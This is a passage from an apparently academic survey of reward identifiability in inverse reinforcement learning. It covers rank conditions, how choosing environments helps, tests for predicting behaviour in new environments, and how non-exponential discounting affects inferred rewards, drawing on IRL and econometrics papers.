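The resulting matrix had 48 columns and a rank of 42, but identification up to a constant requires a rank of 47. Counting potentials accounts for all six missing dimensions. One is the harmless constant. Two come from the three demand levels, because the airlines' actions do not affect demand in the main version of the model. The other three come from the four possible combinations of last quarter's actions, because the memory of those actions updates in the same way in all six groups. More data of this kind would not raise the rank above 42, so the first objection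 applies to this test as well as the second.

Even the identified part of the reward was hard to measure. Liu and Lin's 95 per cent interval for the best-measured effect that depends on Southwest was 52.7 logit units wide, where a logit unit is a change of 1 in the log-odds of a choice. American's observed choices, from least to most likely, span only 8.9 units. Narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much information, since (52.7/8.9)² is about 35. Liu and Lin present this figure as a benchmark for the design, not as a number of routes to collect.

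The data could not even reject a model in which American's reward ignores Southwest. Assuming that model shrinks the best-measured interval to 0.29 units. The added precision comes from the assumption, since the flight data are the same.

Liu and Lin repeated the exercise with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.99 instead of 0.95, and with four other ways of defining the states and groups. Every time, the interval was wider than the range of observed behaviour.

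The test has serious limits, and Liu and Lin call it a diagnostic of the data, not an estimate of Southwest's effect on American. The six groups probably fail the first of the five conditions, a shared reward, because jet fuel cost 36 per cent more in the later period and the routes differ by design. Liu and Lin argue that the data therefore fall further short than the test shows, since some of the measured variation comes from different circumstances rather than different policies. Some of it also comes from chance. The typical cell used to estimate Southwest's policy held eight observations, and in three of the five versions the policies differed no more than they would from random sampling alone.

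The paper is also unclear about how often Southwest was active. The main text gives 95.4 per cent of the route-quarters, which would explain why Southwest's behaviour varied so little. An appendix gives averages of about 50 per cent for what appears to be the same pair of airlines, and the paper does not reconcile the two. If the lower figure is right, small samples explain the weak results better than a rival that was almost always present. Limiting the sample to routes where both carriers appear may also have removed useful contrasts.

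Six groups that looked different, with more than two thousand observations in total, gave almost no information about how one airline's presence affects the other's reward. The number of environments therefore may not show whether data vary enough to identify rewards. The test covers only one pair of airlines, so it doesn't show that found data fail in general.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter can avoid both problems by making the environments very different from each other and by giving people control over things they can't normally influence. For example, people can't control the weather, but an experimenter can let them choose between a sunny place and a rainy one.

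Amin and Singh (2016) gave the first formal treatment in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and that the person always takes the best action. Because the choices have no randomness, the observer can't learn the scale of the reward, so the aim is to rate every state from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

If the experimenter can create any transition law, the procedure has two stages. The first is a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in a state forever or move to its partner. The person's choice shows which of the two they prefer. One experiment tests every pair at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

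In the second stage, the person in each remaining state can stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If they take the gamble, they value it at least as much as staying. The experimenter adjusts α for all states in parallel and repeats the experiment, halving the range of possible rewards for each state every time. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

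Few experimenters can create any transition law they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed set of environments. Their greedy algorithm tracks every reward consistent with the behaviour so far. At each step it picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the largest share of these rewards, whatever the person does. They prove that the algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. The exact calculation is usually too hard, so in practice the algorithm uses random samples of environments and rewards.

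Amin and Singh tested the idea on simulated agents in a maze of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of more than a thousand combinations of maze and method left an error above 5, half the largest reward. They report that choosing a series of mazes with the greedy algorithm effectively identified the reward.

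*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a version of the problem closer to everyday work, in which a person brings the same lasting preferences to many tasks and each task adds a known reward. In parking, for example, the task reward is for getting into the space, and the lasting preferences include not boxing in the neighbours.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can infer the person's own rewards by varying the task reward. In every state the person either stays or leaves for a reference state, and the learner raises or lowers the task reward for staying until the person is indifferent between the two. If the person's rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine the reward of every state to within 0.01, however many states there are.

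The number of demonstrations understates the work, because each demonstration includes a decision in every state. With 10,000 states, seven demonstrations require 70,000 decisions. The number of demonstrations understates the work in the 2016 method for the same reason.

Both methods also depend on people choosing without error. The search moves towards the point where the two options are equally good, and near that point a soft-optimal person chooses almost at random. If one option is better by a tenth of the noise level λ, the person picks it only 52.5 per cent of the time, and an experimenter needs about 1,600 repetitions to be confident which is better by the two-standard-error rule used above. With soft-optimal people, the experimenter would do better to offer clearly unequal options and estimate the difference from how often people choose each one.

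### When nobody controls the tasks

Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks, which is closer to using found data. The learner proposes a way of doing each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if the proposal falls short of the best by more than a tolerance ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every set of preferences still possible, and acts on the set at its centre. Each demonstration cuts the ellipsoid through the middle, and the learner draws a smaller one around the part that remains.

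The number of corrections is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of features in the reward. With 10 features and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 corrections. This is a worst case, but Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than a number proportional to d log(1/ε). If the person shows a single run through the task instead of a complete policy, the limit grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε². The person also has to check every proposal, including the good ones.

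The guarantee limits the learner's mistakes but doesn't ensure that it finds the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy a single demonstration without ever learning why the person acts that way. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner has found the reward, to within the tolerance, once its behavior wouldn't surprise the person on any possible task. But the learner can't ensure this unless it can choose some of the tasks.

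Choosing only the task reward partly solves the problem. Amin and colleagues show that in a fixed environment, doing so identifies people's lasting preferences if the available policies lead to sufficiently varied outcomes. The less the outcomes vary in some direction, the larger the possible error. For example, if all policies lead to the same amount of sunshine, paying people to behave differently reveals nothing about their taste for it, and learning that taste requires a new environment.

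The theory therefore supports choosing environments, but there is little evidence that this works with people. The maze experiment used simulated agents, and the 2017 paper's main results are proofs. In 2024, Kleine Buening and colleagues returned to designing environments for IRL. In settings such as road traffic, many of the most informative environments would be unsafe or impossible to build.

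Researchers could choose which real environments to record, rather than inventing environments or taking whatever data exist. The menu in Amin and Singh's greedy algorithm could be a list of real places or times, from which a researcher picks the next one to record. This would avoid recording near-copies of environments already in the data. But it can't reveal more than all the places or times on the list would reveal together, so choosing carefully can't compensate for a list whose entries all share an exogenous variable or differ only slightly.

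## The case that partial identification is enough

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour may not need to know the whole reward, because several rewards can fit the same records and still predict the same behaviour in a new environment. On this view, identifying the reward up to a constant is too high a standard, and it is more useful to ask which predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data.

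An observer can predict correctly without knowing part of the reward, such as the driver's taste for sunshine. Rolland and colleagues turned this observation into a general test.

### A test for a new environment

Suppose an observer has records from two environments and wants to predict behaviour in a third, whose transition law and discount factor they know. Let M₁₂ be the matrix from the rank condition for the two observed environments. Let M₁₂₃ be the larger matrix that would apply if the observer also had a record from the third. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two records gives the right behaviour in the third environment if and only if

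rank M₁₂₃ = rank M₁₂ + |S|.

The third environment adds |S| unknowns, the values of its states. If the rank also rises by |S|, the larger system has as much freedom left as the smaller one. All the rewards that the first two records allow then predict the same behaviour in the third environment, so watching someone there would rule none of them out. If the rank rises by more than |S|, those rewards don't all predict the same behaviour there, and a third record would rule some of them out.

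With only one observed environment, the test requires the matrix for the observed and new environments together to have rank |S|, which is 2 in the two-room example. If the observer has seen behaviour with the reliable door and wants to predict behaviour with the jammed one, the rank is 3, so the test fails. This is the correct result, because the constant reward and the uneven reward both fit the observed behaviour but imply different behaviour with the jammed door.

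Rolland and colleagues' clearest success is the windy grid, which has 400 states, one for each combination of 100 squares and four wind directions. At each step, the wind pushes the agent one square in addition to the agent's own move, then changes direction at random. The environments differ in how often each wind blows. Records from four of them did not identify the reward, and further records did not help. But the reward recovered from those four still gave the optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of them had.

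Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four environments were enough because there are four wind directions. A short calculation supports this. After four sufficiently different wind patterns, the only potentials still undetermined are those that add one number for the square to another for the wind direction. The part for the square gives the same shaping term under every wind pattern, since the pattern doesn't affect where a given move leads under a given wind. The part for the wind amounts to a preference for certain winds, which the agent can't act on. Neither part can therefore change behaviour under a fifth pattern, even though, by this count, 102 degrees of freedom remain in the reward besides the harmless constant.

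The same calculation shows that the prediction could fail if someone built a wall across the grid. Some moves would then lead to different squares, so the part of the potential that depends on the square would produce a different shaping term. Two rewards that led to the same behavior under every wind could then lead to different routes around the wall.

The test also succeeded in the investment model. It showed that observing the firm in two environments, where productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, was enough to predict its investment when the standard deviation was 0.6. A new environment can therefore differ greatly from the observed ones and still pass the test, as long as the difference lies in something the person can't influence.

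### How different the environments are

Rolland and colleagues' rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes the observer knows the policies exactly. With a finite sample, an observer can only find a reward under which the recorded behaviour is close to optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank condition with principal angles, which measure how far apart two environments are.

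In the two-room example, apart from the harmless constant, a shaping term has two coordinates, which are how much more it adds in A than in B for "stay" and for "switch". If the potentials of A and B differ by D, the coordinates with the reliable door are 0.1D and 1.9D, so all its shaping terms lie on one line through the origin. With the door that fails 20 per cent of the time, the coordinates are 0.46D and 1.54D, which lie on a different line about 14 degrees from the first.

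An observer with both records knows that the error in the estimated reward lies close to both lines. The error must therefore be small if the lines meet at a wide angle, but it can be large if the angle is narrow.

| Second environment | Angle to the reliable door | 1/sin²(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Door jammed | 42° | 8 |
| Door fails 20% of the time | 14° | 71 |
| Door fails 1% of the time | 0.6° | about 40,000 |

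In larger problems, the shaping terms of each environment fill a space with |S| dimensions, and two such spaces have several principal angles between them. The first is always zero, because both spaces contain the harmless constant. The second, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the environments meet the rank condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

ε ≤ ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Here ε̂ is the most that either demonstrator's behaviour falls short of optimal under the recovered reward. On the left, ε is the most that someone could lose, in true reward, by acting on the recovered reward in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on how noisy the choices are. The third column of the table shows how the angle alone affects the bound.

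The bound is useful for comparing pairs of environments but not for forecasting a loss. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, a noise level of 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constants that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive contribute a factor of more than 400 trillion to the bound. They stress that this is a worst case. In their simulations, two demonstrators crossed a grid with winds from different directions. Stronger winds made the angle larger, and the recovered rewards then worked better in new environments.

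A second result requires demonstrations from only one environment. If the largest principal angle between that environment and a new one is small, optimizing the learned reward in the new environment gives nearly optimal performance under the true reward. This is reassuring for small changes, such as slightly worn brakes.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make Rolland and colleagues' test a matter of degree. For rewards built from known features, they take the ratio of how much a demonstration in a given environment would reveal to how much the data already reveal. Once the observer has a reasonable first estimate, the loss from using the reward in that environment is at most this ratio times a term for the estimation error. The risk is therefore greatest in environments where the observer would learn most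 from a new demonstration.

Their algorithm uses the ratio to choose where to collect the next demonstration, and in simulations it needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as other methods. The guarantee covers a list of environments fixed in advance. In any other environment, the loss can include a bias that more demonstrations from the listed environments won't remove.

### Which predictions survive

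Economists have studied for longer which forecasts depend on the part of the reward that the data don't identify. The results that most support the view that partial identification is enough are about changes that don't affect the transition law.

Rawat and Rust call the reward λ log π(a|s) the trivial estimator because it contains nothing beyond the observed policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that it is still enough to compare policies. It differs from the true reward by a shaping term. Under any policy, the discounted shaping terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's total reward therefore shifts by the same amount, so the differences between policies are correct.

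This lets an observer predict how a doctor would act if one treatment were no longer available, and how much worse off the doctor would be by their own standards. Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to compute confidence intervals for these quantities when flexible machine-learning methods are used to estimate the policy. Both policies must operate under the original transition law and discount factor. If the transition law or discount factor changes, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the comparison generally depends on which reward is true.

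Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, cover a much wider range of changes. They write the unknown part of the reward as a list of free numbers, one for each state, and ask whether predicted behaviour depends on them. Predicted behaviour doesn't depend on these numbers if the change removes an action or adds a known amount to the reward, but it generally does if the change alters the transition law, scales a reward by a percentage, or gives one group of people the rewards of another.

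The two rooms show why changing a reward by a percentage is riskier than changing it by a fixed amount. If someone pays the person 1 extra for switching, the constant and uneven rewards still predict the same behaviour, because they still differ by the same shaping term. If a policy instead halves the reward for switching, the predictions differ. A constant reward of zero doesn't change, so the person still switches half the time. Under the uneven reward, the person would switch about 31 per cent of the time in A and 57 per cent in B.

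Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that this matters for ordinary policy questions. In a simulated market, firms pay to enter, pay fixed costs while they operate and recover some scrap value when they leave. Records of entry and exit can't separate the three, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. Setting the fixed costs to zero makes operating look more profitable than it is, and matching the records then requires entry costs and scrap values that are too high. The model fits the records perfectly, but it exaggerates the effect of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can give the predicted effect the wrong sign.

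They then turned to real data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. Paul Scott, one of the three, had earlier modelled these decisions with some of the costs of switching between land uses set to zero. The team rejected that assumption after using land resale prices as a separate measure of how much owners valued their land. But the models with and without the assumption gave the same long-run response of planting to crop returns, because that response is the same under every reward that fits the records. The two models gave different responses, even in direction, to an increase in the cost of replanting, similar to the effect of a fertiliser tax. The farmland study is good evidence for the position, because the same data supported one forecast but not the other, and the theory could be used to determine which.

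Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an observer must be able to predict behaviour to measure a change in welfare, but that predicting behaviour isn't always enough. In the windy grid, for example, the observer can predict every move the agent would make under a calmer wind pattern without knowing whether the agent would be better off.

When the compatible rewards disagree, an observer can still report the range of their predictions. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the data and assumptions support, for both behaviour and average welfare. The width depends heavily on the assumptions. In the two rooms, if the observer assumes nothing about the size of rewards, the predictions for someone in A range from almost never trying the jammed door to almost always trying it. If all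 rewards lie between −1 and 1, the predicted chance of trying the door is between 28 and 72 per cent, which still allows a clear preference either way.

### Acting when the rewards disagree

A robot in a new environment has to choose one policy, even when it has a range of predictions. Many existing methods use whichever compatible reward their algorithm happens to find. A more cautious approach is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, but this can be hard to compute and can make the robot too conservative.

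Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose that the robot plan with a single reward, the average of the compatible rewards. They call this average the centroid and give an explicit formula for it. A policy's total discounted reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that is optimal for the centroid also does best on average across the compatible rewards.

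The set of compatible rewards is unbounded because an observer can add shaping terms of any size, so an average exists only over a bounded part of it. Researchers commonly treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some behaviours, since more of these rewards lead to some policies than to others. They choose the bounds so that every policy the demonstrator might have shown has equal weight.

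This is a sensible rule for someone with no other information, but it doesn't add any. In the two rooms, the record of coin flips treats A and B alike. Any average that also treats them alike is a constant reward, which predicts even odds at the jammed door. If the person has the uneven reward, averaging leaves that prediction as wrong as before.

Another way to deal with disagreement is to use more people to shrink the set of compatible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this with demonstrators who make mistakes. Each demonstrator has a declared limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. It does not require a soft-optimal rule or any other model of how people make errors, which relaxes the fifth condition.

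Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it makes the set strictly smaller if the newcomer's limit is below α/|Z|. Here |Z| is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the newcomer spends on other pairs. If earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the newcomer spends a fifth of their time on other pairs, the limit must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the method scales rewards to add up to 1 across all pairs, so a typical reward is also very small.

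Kim and colleagues also prove that, with enough coverage, imperfect demonstrators can reveal as much as a perfect one, even if none of them is close to optimal. All of this assumes that no demonstrator performs worse than declared. If one does, the method can rule out the true reward.

In this theory, all the demonstrators act in the same environment. At best, their behavior narrows the possible rewards to the set that a perfect demonstrator's behavior would leave there, and that set still contains rewards that differ by shaping. A group of people with different skills can therefore make up for the lack of a perfect demonstrator, but not for the lack of a second environment.

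### When the new environment gives people more control

Rolland and colleagues' test requires the transition law of the new environment. An economist studying a petrol tax may be able to write that law down, but a company that sells a robot to thousands of homes can't. At best, the company can run the test on a list of likely homes. If it wants a guarantee for homes that could differ in any way, it needs to know the reward up to a constant.

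The position is weakest when people in the new environment can control something they couldn't control before. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, which we can call cloudy and sunny. The person has two actions and gets a reward of 1 for every sunny step. In the first environment, the next step is cloudy with probability 0.75 whatever the person does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, but taking one of the actions in the cloudy state raises it by a small amount β.

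The opposite reward, −1 for every sunny step, fits the first record perfectly and the second almost perfectly. With β at 0.01, someone under cloud in the second city takes the action that prolongs the cloud 49.8 per cent of the time if they like sunshine and 50.2 per cent if they hate it. An observer would need about 50,000 of these choices to separate these two rates by two standard errors.

Suppose the person then moves to a place where, under cloud, they can either stay or leave for permanent sunshine. At each step, someone who likes sunshine has about a 21 per cent chance of staying, while the opposite reward predicts 96 per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that acting on the opposite reward loses about 4.81, out of a best possible total of 16.2. The new transition law printed in their paper seems to contain a slip, because it gives a loss of only about 1.1, while the law described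 here gives their 4.81.

Rolland and colleagues' test correctly fails for the new place if β is exactly zero. If β is even slightly above zero, the two cities meet the rank condition, so the test passes for every new environment. That result is correct for an observer who knows the policies exactly, but one who sees only a few thousand choices could easily recover the opposite reward.

Control can change in this way without anyone changing the environment. Records of individual drivers do not determine how much they dislike traffic, but a company that routes a large fleet of cars can affect how busy the roads are. If the company uses a reward learned from those records, its decisions about traffic will depend on the part of the reward that the records did not determine.

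## How people discount the future, and what that does to the inference

An observer can identify a reward from people who differ in patience, even if the environment stays the same, because they weigh the same future differently. The proofs assume that people discount exponentially and that the observer knows each person's discount factor. Real records rarely include discount factors, and people may not discount exponentially.

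In the two-room example, assuming the wrong discount factors can make the inferred reward very wrong. Someone with the uneven reward chooses at random in A if their discount factor is 0.9, but switches about 55 times for each time they stay if it is 0.5. An observer who knows both factors can work out that the immediate reward in A is 9 higher for switching than for staying. If the observer thinks the impatient person's factor is 0.8, the difference comes out as 36. If the observer swaps the two factors, it comes out as −5, so switching seems to have a lower immediate reward than staying. Each of the three rewards, combined with the factors assumed in deriving it, reproduces both people's records exactly, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the fit.

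### Joining a gym

Under exponential discounting, every step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay t has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The classic example, which the economist Richard Thaler gave in 1981, is that people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. With k = 2 per day, two apples tomorrow are worth only two-thirds of an apple today. After a year's delay, one more day barely changes the weight, so two apples are worth almost twice as much as one.

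*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows how such reversals affect IRL. In its example, a person can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1. After joining, they can go home or exercise. Exercising has a reward of −16 and brings a benefit of 30 one step later.

With k = 1, the weights at the start are 1 for joining, 1/2 for exercising and 1/3 for the benefit. Joining and exercising is therefore worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, the effort is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 and the person would now rather go home.

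What they do next depends on how they deal with the change of mind, and Skalse and Abate define three types of agent:

- A resolute agent keeps to the plan that looked best at the start, so they join and exercise.
- A naive agent makes a new plan at every step and wrongly expects to follow it, so they join and then go home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees their own later choices and takes them as given. They know they wouldn't exercise, so they never join.

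The three types behave identically under exponential discounting, because the best plan at the start is still the best plan later. No other kind of discounting has this property.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will therefore wrongly conclude that the naive person likes buying gym memberships. Going home from the gym has a reward of 0, so an exponential discounter who intends to go home would buy a membership only if they enjoyed buying it.

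### What one environment leaves undetermined

Skalse and Abate then add noise to each type's choices using the soft-optimal rule, and ask what an observer with unlimited data from one environment could learn. They assume that every task ends within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity over an endless task.

The paper proves that a sophisticated person's policy determines the reward up to "sophisticated potential shaping" (Theorem 6). Two rewards differ in this way if, in each state, switching from one to the other changes the sophisticated person's value for every action by the same amount. The same result holds for naive people, using the action values that a naive person would calculate (Theorem 7). Unlike ordinary shaping terms, these changes have no simple formula, but an observer who knows the environment can compute them by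 working backwards from the end of the task. The paper does not give an exact description for resolute people, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed.

As with exponential discounting, one number per state remains undetermined, but this doesn't affect predictions about the same person in the same environment. Theorems 8 and 9 concern an observer who wants to use the reward with a different way of discounting. A common reason would be to find the best policy under exponential discounting, so that an assistant could help someone follow a consistent plan.

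Let d₁(t) be the weight that the observed person gives to a reward at delay t, and let d₂(t) be the weight in the intended use. By Theorem 8, if d₁ and d₂ differ at any delay up to |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, there is an environment in which every reward has another that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂.

Theorem 9 requires a larger difference between the discount functions but applies to almost every environment. Some action must affect the chance of reaching some state before the end, and the first-step ratios d₁(1)/d₁(0) and d₂(1)/d₂(0) must differ. Under these conditions, every reward has a rival of the same kind. If the observed person's first-step ratio is not γ, the rival can also have a different optimal policy under exponential discounting with factor γ.

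In the gym example, we can add 20 to the reward for joining and subtract 40 from both options after joining. The rewards are then 19 for joining, −56 for exercising, −40 for going home from the gym and 30 for the benefit. At the gym, both options are worse by the same amount, so the choice between them doesn't change. At the start, the loss of 40 has a weight of 1/2, so it exactly cancels the gain of 20. The table gives the value of each plan at the start.

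| Plan | Original reward, hyperbolic | New reward, hyperbolic | Original reward, exponential with γ = 0.9 | New reward, exponential with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Join, then go home | −1 | −1 | −1 | −17 |
| Join, then exercise | 1 | 1 | 8.9 | −7.1 |

Each of the three types of hyperbolic discounter would act the same way under the new reward as under the original. But an assistant planning with γ = 0.9 would tell the person to join the gym and exercise under the original reward, and to stay away from the gym under the new one.

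With γ = 0.5, the first-step ratios match and these two rewards lead to the same best policy. But even when the ratios match, the data may not determine the best policy. Suppose the rewards were 0.5 for joining, −7 for exercising and 12 for the benefit. A naive person would behave as before, since joining and exercising is still worth 1 at the start and exercising is still worth −1 at the gym. With γ = 0.5, the best policy under this reward is to join and go straight home, while under the original reward it is never to join.

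These theorems are often useful as a warning about hyperbolic discounting, but they apply to any change in discounting. In the two rooms, for example, both discount functions are exponential, yet the constant and uneven rewards fit the same person when the discount factor is 0.9 and predict different behaviour when it is 0.5.

### Hyperbolic discounting in several environments

Every result in Skalse and Abate's paper concerns a single environment. They note that earlier work on identification, including Cao and colleagues' work on several environments, assumes exponential discounting. There seems to be no published theorem on when several environments identify the reward of hyperbolic discounters.

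A partial answer comes from quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model that economists use. It gives a reward now a weight of 1, and rewards at later steps weights of βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The long-run discount factor δ works as in exponential discounting, and β, which is between 0 and 1, further scales every reward that isn't immediate. A person with a β below 1 is present-biased. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated present-biased people, who choose by the soft-optimal rule and correctly foresee their own noisy choices.

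In their model, once β and δ are known and the policy has been observed, the reward for one reference action determines the rewards for all the others through linear equations. Two environments give two sets of equations for the same rewards. Let T_a be the transition table for action a, let T_0 be the table for the reference action, and let T̄ be the average table under the person's own choices. For each environment, define

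M = [I − δ(βT_0 + (1 − β)T̄)]⁻¹.

Subtracting one set of equations from the other leaves only the reference rewards unknown. They are identified up to a constant if the matrix that stacks

β₁δ₁(T¹_a − T¹_0)M₁ − β₂δ₂(T²_a − T²_0)M₂

for every other action a has rank |S| − 1. The reliable door and the door that fails 20 per cent of the time pass this test, whether the person has the constant reward or the uneven one.

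Present bias therefore doesn't by itself prevent an observer from learning rewards from varied environments, but the observer has to know how strong the bias is and whether people foresee it. This calculation covers only sophisticated people with quasi-hyperbolic weights. A naive person's action values depend on plans they won't carry out, so the observer can't simply use the observed policy in place of those plans.

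### Do people discount hyperbolically?

Skalse and Abate cite many experiments in which a hyperbolic discount curve fits the choices of people and other animals better than an exponential one. The widest test across countries is *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), by Kai Ruggeri and colleagues, who asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money received at different times. They looked for five patterns that exponential discounting can't explain, including present bias, and found them consistently across the sample.

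This is strong evidence against assuming that everyone discounts exponentially, but weaker evidence for the hyperbolic curve. One of the five patterns was subadditivity, meaning that people discount more over a delay when it is split into shorter ones. Daniel Read argued in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?* (2001) that subadditivity can produce results that look hyperbolic. In his three experiments, people showed strong subadditivity, but they didn't become more patient as the same interval moved further into the future.

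Present bias also depends on the kind of reward. In *Working over Time*, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found very little present bias in choices about money and considerably more in choices about when to do tedious work. People can borrow or save, so they need not enjoy money on the day they receive it, whereas work is unpleasant while they do it. The people with more present bias about work were also more likely to want a way to commit in advance.

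An observer therefore can't take a discount curve from an experiment about money and apply it to driving. The time scales differ too. Someone who discounts hyperbolically at 1 per cent per day gives a reward one minute away more than 99.999 per cent of its full weight. Over a lane change, this is practically no discounting. If drivers do differ in patience over a few seconds, the difference must come from something these experiments did not measure, such as how far ahead each driver looks.

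### Learning discount factors from behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the discount factors could try to estimate them together with the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* considers experts who share a reward and an environment but have different, unknown discount factors. For example, doctors in an intensive care unit may differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator because some give more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition.

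The method relies on having more experts because each one adds |S| × |A| equations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, but only |S| unknown values and one unknown discount factor. With enough experts, the equations may have a solution only if the assumed discount factors are right. In a small test problem with two experts, every pair of factors tested gave a unique reward that fitted both policies perfectly, but about 40 per cent of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With three experts, only the true factors allowed a perfect fit, both in this problem and in two others.

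This is encouraging, but the search used steps of 0.01 and exact policies. It also assumed that the reward doesn't depend on the action, which rules out many of the alternatives. Extra people don't always help, either. In the two rooms, if the reward can depend on the action, no number of people with the uneven reward would be enough to identify their discount factors, because each new person's factor can be adjusted to fit their behaviour.

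Economists usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, examine a popular way to estimate it using something that changes a person's future but not their present. The method assumes that an action has the same immediate reward in two states but leads to different prospects, which they call an exclusion restriction.

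One example comes from American drug insurance. In the data, patients paid 25 per cent of the cost of their medicines until total spending for the year reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who looks ahead cuts back as spending approaches $2,510, even though a prescription still costs them the same as before, while one who ignores the future cuts back only after passing that threshold. The size of the early cutback shows how much patients care about the future.

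In the equation behind this argument, the difference in log-odds between the two states equals the discount factor times the difference in future value. But the future value also depends on the discount factor, so more than one discount factor can satisfy the equation. A small response could come from an impatient person with a lot at stake or a patient person with little at stake. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit perfectly.

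They prove that the possible discount factors are always isolated points, with only finitely many below any limit less than 1. Only one discount factor is possible in some common problems, such as deciding when to replace a bus engine, because replacement removes the effects of earlier choices. Combining several exclusion restrictions can also rule out false solutions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, describes a result in which assuming the form of the reward generally identifies both the discount factor and the reward's parameters.

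Abbring and Daljord's method relies on economists' usual assumption that the reward for one reference action is known in every state, up to a constant. An observer who needs a second environment because those rewards are unknown therefore can't use this method to find the discount factor.

### Learning how present-biased people are

Present bias adds another unknown, β, to the discount factor δ. Abbring and colleagues prove that, for any choice of β and δ and any assumed reference rewards, some reward perfectly explains a sophisticated person's behaviour. So without further restrictions, a record from one environment can't show whether the person is present-biased.

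They therefore use two exclusion restrictions, one for each unknown. With three periods, a person in the second period weighs the present against a single future period, so their response reveals the product βδ. In the first period, they also weigh the second period against the third, and they discount the third relative to the second by δ alone. If the environment varies enough, their first-period response then separates β from δ.

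Longer problems can have several solutions. If the restrictions apply in periods t_a and t_b of a problem with T periods, usually at most (T − t_a)(T − t_b) pairs of β and δ fit. With ten periods and restrictions in the first and second, the limit is 72 pairs.

The data may also provide little evidence about which pair is right. In simulations of the three-period model, Abbring and colleagues estimated the product βδ precisely but β and δ separately much less precisely, because raising β has almost the same effect on choices as raising δ. They report the same problem with data on margarine purchases, although the published version leaves out the estimates. Nearly identical environments cause the same kind of weak identification.

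They suggest looking for preference reversals directly, by checking whether people are willing to restrict their own future choices. In the gym example, a sophisticated person would give up as much as 1 unit of reward at the start for a contract that forced them to exercise after joining. An exponential discounter would not give up any reward to remove an option. A naive person wouldn't either, because they expect to exercise anyway, so this evidence reveals only the people who know about their bias.

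In *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang (2015) had earlier tried to estimate present bias and naivety. They applied their method to women's decisions about mammograms, which cause discomfort now and bring a benefit later, and reported evidence of both present bias and naivety. They too relied on exclusion restrictions, using variables that affect a woman's prospects but not the immediate reward of a mammogram.

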